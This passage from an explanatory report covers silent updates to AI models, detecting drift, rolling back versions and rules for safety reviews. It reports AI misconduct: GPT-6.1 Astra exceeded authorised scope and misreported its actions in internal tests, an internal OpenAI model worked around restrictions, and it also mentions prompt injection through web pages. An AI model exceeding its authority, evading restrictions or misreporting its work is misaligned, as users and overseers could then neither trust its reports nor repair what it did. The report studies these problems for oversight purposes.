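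Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a later method that does not need log probabilities. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely. When the model is set to choose its most likely token nearly every time, even a small change to the model can change which one it chooses. They found such prompts easily for most of the endpoints they tested, and report that the method performs about as well as the best ones that use log probabilities.

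### Does a fixed snapshot always behave the same way?

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested the same GPT-4.1 snapshot in September 2025 and September 2026. Each time, the model read 5,400 requests to invest in an imaginary startup, with the same pitch but different founders. In 2025, founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more money than others. A year later, they received 0.37 more, and an advantage for founders with French names had disappeared.

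A joint test of nine such effects showed a significant change (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect was significant after the strictest correction for multiple testing. The second run and a third, five weeks later, gave similar results, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation for the change over the year. However, the 2025 records do not include the model name that OpenAI's API returned, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 answered is the code that sent the requests. If the change is real, its cause may lie outside the model's weights. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company's infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can affect a model's output.

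*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o snapshot, acting as an evaluator, strongly influenced an AI agent's preferences in May 2026 but had exactly zero influence in all eight runs when researchers repeated the experiment in June. They concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. They had checked the procedure and the model's name, but a fault in the serving software or in their own code could also have produced a zero every time. Hourly log probabilities for those two months would have helped to settle the question. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the same snapshot in the second half of 2025 without an alarm.

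Even a careful attempt to restore old settings can fail. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model used its thinking mode in 59% of runs in June, but in every run during a later attempt to recreate the original set-up. One part of the bias being measured had halved while another had stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The paper recommends that researchers record the date and the answers to some fixed test questions as well as the model's name.

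### The audit of Claude Code

The most detailed outside investigation of a product covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April 2026. Stella Laurenzo posted it on Claude Code's GitHub page in April, under an account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked to her. The same figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Ben Vanik says Claude wrote from his data.

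The audit counted how often Claude read files before changing them and how often the user had to interrupt it:

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Anthropic's report does not mention the audit, but two of the causes it confirmed fall within the audit's dates and could have contributed to what Laurenzo reported. These were the lower default effort from 4 March and the reasoning bug from 26 March. The brevity instruction came after the logs ended.

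These causes cannot explain the largest part of the decline, which came earlier. About four-fifths of the fall in files read per edit had happened by the middle period, most of which was before 4 March. The audit also estimated that Claude's typical reasoning had shortened by 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, suggested on the forum Hacker News that one cause was "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think. Anthropic had made it the default on 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, but does not mention this change in its report. The audit's first period also began before Opus 4.6 came out, so the audit partly compares two different models.

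The audit attributed much of the decline to another change, in which Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning to users. It found that the share of reasoning hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% by 12 March. Cherny confirmed that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning but said this affected only the display. The audit's own estimates support him, because typical reasoning was about 560 characters long just before the change and 600 afterwards.

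Some users suspected that Anthropic had been rationing computing power, but the company denied that its changes were due to a shortage, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The audit found that reasoning varied more by time of day after 8 March, and presented this as a sign of rationing. But on average Claude reasoned less outside American working hours, the opposite of what the users' theory predicted.

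Some of the audit's other evidence is weak. A script that stopped Claude from giving up early was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik had written it in response to that behaviour. The workload also grew, from at most three sessions at once in February to between five and ten or more in March. Harder or less closely supervised work could have caused more interruptions even with the same model.

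Adaptive thinking remains a plausible cause. Cherny told another user that their sessions had used high effort throughout, so the lower default was not the cause. In the turns where Claude had invented facts, it had done no reasoning. He said the team was investigating and suggested turning adaptive thinking off, but the user reported similarly poor results after doing so.

The audit shows that users can detect and date a real change if they keep detailed records, but that they can also easily blame the wrong change. Log-probability checks on the API would not have helped, because the faults Anthropic confirmed were in the products built around the models.

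### Complaints about unchanged models

Willison notes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, and that may be true of some of the 2025 complaints about Codex. Tibo and his colleagues had seen no immediate sign that Codex had declined, either when OpenAI used it internally or in the main product measurements. They found only small faults, though they missed at least one regression.

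People's standards can also rise while a model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters compared answers from two unnamed models and could choose the better one, call a tie or say that both were bad. The study included only dated snapshots and models with fixed open weights.

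For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same network address, which suggests individual voters became harsher. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes with a winner.

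Hidden changes to the models are an unlikely explanation, because the trend was similar across many models from different companies. When the researchers used votes on other models to correct for this shared trend, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. They also tested whether harder questions could explain the rise, but it remained after they accounted for measures of difficulty and topic. They did not have the text of the prompts, so they could not rule out subtler differences.

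A user who remembers a model as better six months ago may be mistaken about why they are now disappointed. Saving old answers and comparing them with new answers to the same prompts, without knowing which is which, is more reliable than relying on memory.

### What customers can do

Customers who use an API can request a fixed snapshot instead of an alias, and record the date of each answer and the model name returned with it. They also need to read the provider's announcements. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. According to Facchini, Google disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

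Customers can also keep a regression test set, a collection of prompts they rerun before adopting an update. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers first write down what the model must do, then group their tests by risk and block any update that fails a group's requirements. A company that uses a model to write software might require that more than 95% of the model's database code passes, every structured reply is in the correct format, and no answer contains a security flaw. Separate requirements matter because a model can improve on average while getting worse at something the customer depends on.

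The researchers tested this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code was fairly stable, but the models differed more in how they formatted structured data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspected a silent infrastructure change, though a single failure could easily be due to chance.

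They acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition. A strict pass mark can cause many false alarms. Suppose a model has always made a formatting error in 1% of replies. A customer who required 100 error-free replies would reject it about 63% of the time, even though nothing had changed. A small test can also miss serious faults. If a customer checks 125 independent answers and finds no security flaw, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

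The customer therefore has to decide which failures matter most. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend putting a price on failures that can reasonably be priced, such as a mistaken refund, and setting firm limits on those that cannot, such as a severe clinical error. The customer would then reject any update that exceeded a limit, however much money it saved.

A customer can keep using an old snapshot only while the provider offers it. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and from the same service a year later. OpenAI then announced that it would shut that model down in January 2027. Mistral gave three months' notice before retiring one of the others, although its policy promised six. Facchini examined the terms of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that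 customers would be told about changes in advance.

People who use consumer apps have even less control. Chishti and colleagues ran their tests through Claude's web interface, which did not show a fixed version, so they could record only the displayed name and the time. Users can repeat their saved prompts after an update, but they may be unable to keep the old model if they prefer its answers.

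## When can a developer return to an earlier version?

A developer has more freedom than its customers to return to an earlier version, because it holds the old weights and the software that ran them. It can also deal with a fault in other ways, some of which take only hours. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed a framework for such responses that begins with preparation, before monitoring. This order makes sense, because a company that has kept nothing ready may be able to do little in an emergency except switch the model off.

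The speeds in this table are rough, and assume that staff already know what is wrong.

| Response | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours | The weights keep the fault, and products with other prompts get no benefit |
| Restore a setting | Hours | Helps only if the setting caused the fault |
| Stop a gradual rollout | Minutes to hours | People who already have the new version keep it |
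| Restore the old weights | Hours to days | The old version's own faults return |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Users need a substitute |
| Train a corrected version | Days to months | The fault continues in the meantime |

A company can combine these responses. In April 2025 OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt and then took about 24 hours to restore the older weights.

Finding a fault can take much longer than reversing it. OpenAI restored GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time without further training of the model, but users had gone without it for 25 days.

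Stopping a rollout partway is attractive because the old version is still running for everyone else. Some updates never reach everyone. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's notices, describes an October 2026 update that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering in ordinary chat. It went to users on the free and cheapest plans and those who had not signed in, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. So OpenAI presumably still had the earlier version running in case it needed to reverse the update.

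### What it takes to restore old weights

Returning to an earlier version is easiest when customers reach the model through an API alias. When OpenAI pointed the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a newer snapshot in January 2026, customers could still request the older one by its exact name. A provider can reverse such a change by pointing the alias back to the old snapshot, if the servers running that snapshot have enough capacity for the extra requests.

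Spare capacity is harder to find for a service as large as ChatGPT. Suppose a company runs a new version on 1,000 servers and can spare 100 at a time without slowing the service. Staff take 100 servers out of use, load the old weights, check the answers and return the servers to work, which takes two hours. Switching all 1,000 servers this way takes 20 hours. The company could switch within minutes if it kept another 1,000 servers running the old version, but it would pay for twice the hardware.

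An old version may also need more hardware than its successor. If it uses 25% more computing time per message, those 1,000 servers can handle only 80% as much traffic. At busy times the company would have to limit use, send some people to a smaller model or find more chips.

The old weights also need a suitable prompt. The brevity instruction that Anthropic introduced alongside Opus 4.7 lowered the test scores of both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, so returning Claude Code users to Opus 4.6 with the new prompt would have left part of the problem in place. Developers can avoid this by saving each version's prompt, settings and harness with its weights, and restoring them together.

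An earlier version may also depend on a tool that the newest version no longer uses, and it may not work properly if the developer has deleted that tool. When OpenAI removed the canvas editing window from GPT-5.5 in May 2026, it let paying users keep canvas for a limited time through older models, so it had to maintain the canvas software for as long as it offered the feature with those models.

Stored conversations also complicate a rollback, because the old version has to continue conversations that the faulty version helped to write. Language models tend to follow the style and assumptions of earlier text, so some flattery or false claims could continue even after the weights that produced them are replaced. A saved memory about the user could also carry a mistake into new conversations. Staff could start affected users on new conversations or delete memories saved during the faulty period,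 but users might lose work or details they wanted to keep.

### The o4-mini reversal

On 6 June 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. It had deployed the update less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. OpenAI said it did so because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which are automatic warnings that a message may contain disallowed material.

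In the GPT-4o case five weeks earlier, users had complained publicly before OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI said it withdrew the o4-mini update because of what its own monitoring found. That update was meant to improve answer length, but the monitoring detected a change in something else, which a test of answer length would have missed.

OpenAI did not say how large the increase was, or whether the flagged answers were actually harmful. One possible explanation is that the new answers were longer, which would give an automatic checker more text to flag. If every 100 words had the same small chance of setting off a false alarm, doubling the length of the answers would roughly double the share flagged, even if the content was no worse. OpenAI did not say in its notice whether the new answers were longer or shorter.

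Reversing the update before settling the question was still reasonable. Users lost a change to answer length that was less than a week old, and the previous snapshot was recent. OpenAI could investigate without leaving a possibly worse model in service. The decision would have been harder if the update had also fixed a serious fault.

### The release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026

OpenAI had not begun rolling out GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided against releasing it, though several accounts from late September 2026 describe the company as halting a rollout. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on 28 September that the company had chosen not to release the model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.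 People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

The problems appeared in internal testing. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

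This was therefore a cancelled release, not a rollback. GPT-6 Astra remained in service, and OpenAI had no users to move or conversations to transfer. GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same series as the cancelled model, still began to reach users the next day. Customers who wanted a newer Astra had to wait until GPT-6.2 came out 50 days after the announcement, though OpenAI may not have made that model by correcting GPT-6.1 Astra.

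The cancellation was also separate from OpenAI's training pause that summer. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, on 28 August the company restarted, under new safety and security requirements, the large reinforcement learning run it had held back. The pause delayed a model that did not yet exist, whereas in September OpenAI had a model and decided not to release it.

Experts who spoke to the Science Media Centre generally welcomed the decision but disagreed about what should follow. Fazl Barez said the flaws could pose serious risks, especially if the model had access to real people's data and accounts. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision "one small step on a much larger journey". He said that governments should set enforceable limits, and that slowing development was not the point. Andrea Baronchelli wanted companies to slow deployment while such risks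 remained and to continue research to understand them. He added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

Newman-Griffis has a good point about enforcement, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the passing standard and decided what to do when the model failed. Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful for catching regressions but is a weak safety standard by itself. If the predecessor often takes actions it wasn't authorized to take, a slightly better successor will pass the comparison and still be unsafe.

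### Withdrawal under a government order

A government can force a developer to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Both models returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

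Anthropic's customers needed a substitute for the newer models for almost three weeks. An older Claude model was an obvious choice, but only if it worked with the customer's prompts and tools and was good enough for the task. Customers then had to decide whether to move back to the newer models. A company that had already tested an older version could have switched to it with less disruption, although nobody could have relied on a particular date for the newer models' return.

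Later that month, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before a wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026). OpenAI complied but objected that limited access kept its best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and GPT-5.6 began its wider release on 9 July.

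The request delayed a model the public did not yet depend on, so it disrupted existing products much less than the withdrawal of Anthropic's models did. An executive order President Trump signed earlier in June called for a voluntary process in which developers would share new models with the government 30 days before wider release. The Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to force Anthropic to act.

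### Patch, roll back or wait?

In an invented example, a new version adds 20 cases of a fault per 100,000 messages. The service handles 10 million messages a day, so the new version adds 2,000 cases a day. Staff can halve that number at once with a prompt patch, a change to the system prompt. They can also roll back to the old version in one day or release a corrected version in 14 days.

The table gives the total number of cases over those 14 days. The last column assumes that the old version has a different fault, fixed in the new version, that appears in 5 of every 100,000 messages.

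| Response | Old version has no such fault | Old version has a different fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the corrected version | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Patch the prompt and wait | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Roll back without a patch | 2,000 | 8,500 |
| Patch the prompt, then roll back | 1,000 | 7,500 |

With both a patch and a rollback, the company has 1,000 cases on the first day, while staff restore the old version. If the old version has its own fault that causes 500 cases a day, the other 13 days add 6,500 cases. The total of 7,500 is just over half the number the company would have with the patch alone.

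More generally, let *p* be the daily number of cases with the patch and *o* the daily number from the old version's fault. If a rollback takes *R* days and a corrected version takes *D*, then adding a rollback to the patch avoids this many cases:

(*D* − *R*) × (*p* − *o*)

Here that is 13 × (1,000 − 500), or 6,500. The rollback reduces the number of cases whenever *o* is smaller than *p*, and it helps more if the correction is late. If the corrected version takes 28 days instead of 14, 28,000 cases occur with the patch alone and 14,500 with the patch and rollback. A rollback therefore gives engineers more time to test the correction.

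Counting cases treats the two faults as equally bad. If each case of the old fault does three times as much harm as a case of the new one, its 500 daily cases do as much harm as 1,500 of the new fault's, more than the 1,000 that remain after the patch. The company should then keep the new version and patch it. A rollback may also be a poor choice when the correction is nearly ready. If the correction is two days away, the rollback avoids just 500 cases, and users change versions twice in that time.

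The company may not know at first how well its patch works. To distinguish a fault rate of 20 per 100,000 messages from a rate of 10, staff need about 235,000 messages with the patch and as many without it. The imaginary service handles that many in a little over an hour, so measuring the patch doesn't have to delay the decision if staff can recognise the fault reliably. If the harm took weeks to appear, they would have to decide before knowing how well the patch works.

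Stopping a rollout early can limit the harm more than any of these choices. At 1% of traffic, the same fault adds only 20 cases a day, and staff could return that traffic to the old version with little extra hardware.

### Retired versions and attached users

OpenAI has usually kept a version in ChatGPT for about three months after releasing its successor. The dates below come from the company's notices, including copies on Releasebot.

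| Version | Successor released in ChatGPT | Version leaves ChatGPT | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 Nov 2025 | 13 Feb 2026 | 93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 Dec 2025 | 11 Mar 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 July 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 Sept 2026 | 23 Dec 2026 (planned) | 92 |

The last interval is shorter for ordinary chat, because GPT-6 Sol was not available there until 7 October. Three months is long enough for a developer to reverse most sudden failures. But if a new version causes a harm that takes 100 days to appear, users will usually have lost access to its predecessor by then.

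OpenAI may still have a model's weights after retiring it from ChatGPT. API customers kept access to GPT-5.5 after October, and OpenAI's notice of GPT-5.6's retirement lists several exceptions. For example, some workspaces that need their data processed in the United Arab Emirates will keep GPT-5.6 Terra for now. OpenAI could probably restore these versions more widely, though it might need more servers and older software.

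Every version a company keeps running uses chips and staff time, so companies have a reason to retire old ones. When OpenAI announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in May 2026, it said few people were using them and that it wanted to serve its newer models better. It gave o3 users 90 days and GPT-4.5 users only 30.

Users' attachment can keep an old version available after the developer wants to remove it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it again on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. AI CERTS's *OpenAI Access Tightened*, a weak source, reports that 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o. That figure understates demand, because most people used ChatGPT for free and could not choose GPT-4o by then. Even 0.1% would be 300,000 people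 in a service with 300 million daily users.

The restoration made some people happier, but it also returned them to a model that was more likely than GPT-5 to validate delusional beliefs. Attachment can also make a bad update harder to reverse, because people who like a flattering version may object when the developer withdraws it. Giving more notice lets users prepare but keeps the faulty version in use for longer. A developer that expects to need quick reversals could tell users in advance that it may withdraw a version for safety reasons.

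### Old weaknesses, open weights and finished actions

A rollback can reopen a security hole. An old version may be less safe than when it was first released, because attackers may have since learned to defeat its safeguards, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the model reads. If the new version resists these attacks, returning to the old one gives attackers another chance to use them, and their methods may already be public. The developer can add a filter or turn off web browsing during the rollback, but it has to test those protections with the old version.

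Developers lose most of their control once they publish a model's weights. In the summer of 2025, Altman delayed OpenAI's first open-weight release in years to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. It can publish corrected versions, but it cannot make anyone switch. Users who dislike an update can also keep running their copies of the old weights for as long as they have suitable hardware.

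Restoring an older model also does not undo what an agent has already done, such as deleting a file, sending an email or making a payment. Since September 2025, OpenAI has said in its published rules for its models' behaviour that agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. For example, an agent might move a file to a recycling folder instead of erasing it, or draft a payment for the user to approve.

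These precautions depend on an agent that follows its instructions and describes its work truthfully, the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor. If an agent exceeds its authority and then reports that everything went as planned, users may not know that anything needs repair. A developer can reduce this risk by recording every tool call in a log that the agent can't control and by backing up the files that the agent can change. After a rollback, staff can use the log to find the affected users and the backups to restore what they can.

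## When does a new version need its own safety review?

Companies cannot repeat every safety test after every change. OpenAI made at least six changes under the name GPT-5.2 in about a month, and some altered only the model's thinking time. Developers and regulators therefore need a rule for which changes require a new review, and a badly chosen rule can leave a series of small releases unreviewed.

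### How small steps add up

Suppose a company fully retests a model whenever it scores at least 10% higher on a capability measure than the previous version. It then releases five versions, each scoring 8% higher than the one before. No single step reaches 10%, so the company never fully retests. But 1.08⁵ is about 1.47, so the fifth version scores about 47% higher than the last one the company fully tested.

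If the company instead measures from the last fully tested version, the second step triggers a review, because 1.08² is about 1.17. The count then starts again:

| Version | Score (original = 100) | Gain over previous version | Gain over last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.0 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 116.6 | 8% | 17% (retest) |
| 3 | 126.0 | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 136.0 | 8% | 17% (retest) |
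| 5 | 146.9 | 8% | 8% |

Under this rule, the company must test any version that is 10% or more above the last tested one before releasing it. If gains were measured from the previous version instead, small gains could add up to more than 10% without a test, and companies would have a reason to release more often. A company would have to retest a single release with a 17% gain, but could avoid the test by splitting the same improvement into two releases that each gain less than 10%.

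A company needs a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, because a model's average score over many skills might rise by 3% while its ability to break into computers doubles. A model can also behave worse without becoming more capable. The fault in the April 2025 GPT-4o update was flattery, which tests of hacking or biology would not have detected. Faults can also accumulate. If a company accepts any version whose fault rate is up to 20% higher than its predecessor's, the rate can double in four releases.

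### Compute and calendar triggers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both based the timing of safety evaluations on growth in "effective compute" and months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains in efficiency. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

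Both companies have since revised these policies, but the old figures show how the two triggers work together. Suppose a company releases a version every 50 days, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the last. The fourth version, on day 200, would pass Anthropic's fourfold threshold, and the fifth, on day 250, would pass Google's sixfold threshold. Under either policy, the time limit would have prompted a review first.

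When progress speeds up, a model can change more before a fixed review deadline. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In the illustration above, a model that improves by 8% every 50 days gains about 32% in six months, but it would gain about 74% at twice that pace.

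### California's "substantially modified" models

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If a developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. National Law Review lists the reports among the duties already in effect.

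The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its own published framework how it decides, so two companies could make the same change and only one of them might have to report it. The law also does not specify which earlier version to compare against. A developer could compare each version only with its immediate predecessor, which would allow changes to accumulate as in the example above.

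Computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts, along with the original training run, towards the 10²⁶ threshold that determines which models the law covers. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

*More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, also points out that the wording does not settle whose modifications count. The wording clearly covers a developer that changes its own model, but is less clear about an unconnected company that fine-tunes a model whose weights anyone can download.

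SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information. A company can publish its report on the day of release, so outsiders may get no time to study it before people start using the model. The company also doesn't have to publish the report until it makes the model available to a third party. For models used by its own staff, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

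### The EU Code and "similarly safe" models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets out two levels of review. Developers run lighter tests, which can be automatic, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify. They can base these points on time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, or the tools available to the model. In a full assessment, developers identify the risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, developers add protections and assess again. Developers must complete a full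 assessment before they put a model on the EU market, and repeat it if something undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They can reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

Reusing parts of an earlier safety review is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, because a change in a model's tone should not require a new study of biological weapons. But the developer is the first to decide which parts still apply.

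The Code also relaxes some requirements for models that are similar to existing ones. Signatories normally have to arrange for independent outside evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a developer can skip this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. To show that a model is similarly safe, the developer needs comparable benchmark results and similar characteristics, such as architecture. Usually only the developer of both models has that information, so the exemption suits companies with a long series of related versions. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers need not publish summaries of their reports for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

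Small differences between versions can add up, just as small gains in capability can. If version B is close to A, and C is close to B, C may still differ considerably from A. Regulators can keep these differences from going unnoticed by requiring that each new version be compared with a model that outside evaluators have examined. Version numbers can't determine whether a new review is needed, because they don't show how much a model has changed.

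### How OpenAI applies both sets of rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet the California law and the EU Code. It commits OpenAI to updating a model's report if the company has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The examples are further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to other systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

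The second example is useful because a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. OpenAI acknowledges this elsewhere in the framework by treating a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. A better harness could reveal abilities the tests missed.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

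- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The first exception handles accumulated changes well because it compares the model with the last update to the report instead of the last version. The second depends on how often OpenAI releases models. The median gap between its recent version numbers is 50 days. If OpenAI released a more capable model at that interval and the six-month check fell on a random day, the next release would have about a 60% chance of being less than a month away.

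The harm from this exception is limited, because the new model needs a full assessment before it reaches the EU market. But people may keep using the old model, and the new one may not be released. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its expected launch. If a company doesn't update a report because a successor is due, it should revisit the report if the successor doesn't arrive.

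The framework does not quantify a "material" change or explain which modifications OpenAI considers substantial under California's law. OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but the framework does not require them. Outsiders would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken the rule on small updates.

### Is there time for an outside review?

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compares how long outside testers have had with models before release. It quotes the EU Code's guidance that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most risks and test methods. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release on 7 August, and spent about three weeks on active testing. That was apparently the longest documented period for any recent model.

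OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one week after GPT-6 Sol, so a review of GPT-6.1 Sol lasting twenty business days, or four weeks, would have had to begin three weeks before GPT-6 Sol came out. A company that prepares several models at once could do this, but the testers would have to plan their work without knowing what went wrong with the predecessor in public use. Their results would also apply to the released model only if the company did not change it between testing and release. OpenAI was still changing the GPT-6.2 models in the last days before launch.

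### Should the review come before staff use the model?

All these rules apply most strictly when a model reaches the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is too late, because staff could misuse a powerful model, the model could act against the company's wishes, or somebody could steal its weights. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training begins. The long-running OpenAI model supports METR's point, because it worked around restrictions during internal use at the company.

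In November 2026, Anna Wang proposed a fixed waiting period in the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. In the version she prefers, a company could use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until at least *X* days after giving an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can confirm that the checkpoint staff are using is the one that completed the wait.

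A legislature would set *X*, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Anna Wang expects that *X* will need to grow, because some problems of more capable models are hard to find quickly, such as those involving long tasks, memory or many agents working together.

The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Comparing against that model, the safer of the two starting points in the 10% example, would prevent a company from escaping the rule with a series of small steps. An absolute minimum level of capability would exempt harmless models, and a company that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a newly trained model could counter a harmful one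 that was already causing damage.

The company could keep training while it waited. Anna Wang considered blocking the next checkpoint as well but rejected the idea for two reasons. If every checkpoint submitted for testing stopped the training run, developers would submit fewer of them. Research into better training methods would also continue during the delay, so the next run could produce a larger jump when it started.

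The first reason is convincing, since frequent tests during training are valuable and a company should not have to lose time on each one. But if training continues during the tests and they show on day 8 that a checkpoint deceives people, the company may already have trained its successor for eight days from the same weights. It needs a separate rule for what to do with that run.

A company could also meet a minimum wait of *X* days without testing every model thoroughly. Suppose it files a checkpoint every 10 days and *X* is 60. After the first 60 days, staff would get a new model every 10 days, as they would with no rule, but each would be 60 days old. Six checkpoints would be waiting at any time, and if the safety team could test only two of them thoroughly, the other four would complete the wait with little scrutiny.

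The fingerprint covers only the weights, and the Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 all lay outside them.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Later that month, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a related rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. This speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, was one of his five principles for legislation, which also included risk assessments and outside testing.

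Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. The Straits Times attributed the gap between the two figures to commercial pressure and reported that Amodei might lengthen the wait over time.

| | Anna Wang's proposal | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Use that has to wait | Everything except safety testing | Improving future frontier models | Improving future frontier models |
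| Who can change the length | A legislature | A qualified government agency | Anthropic |

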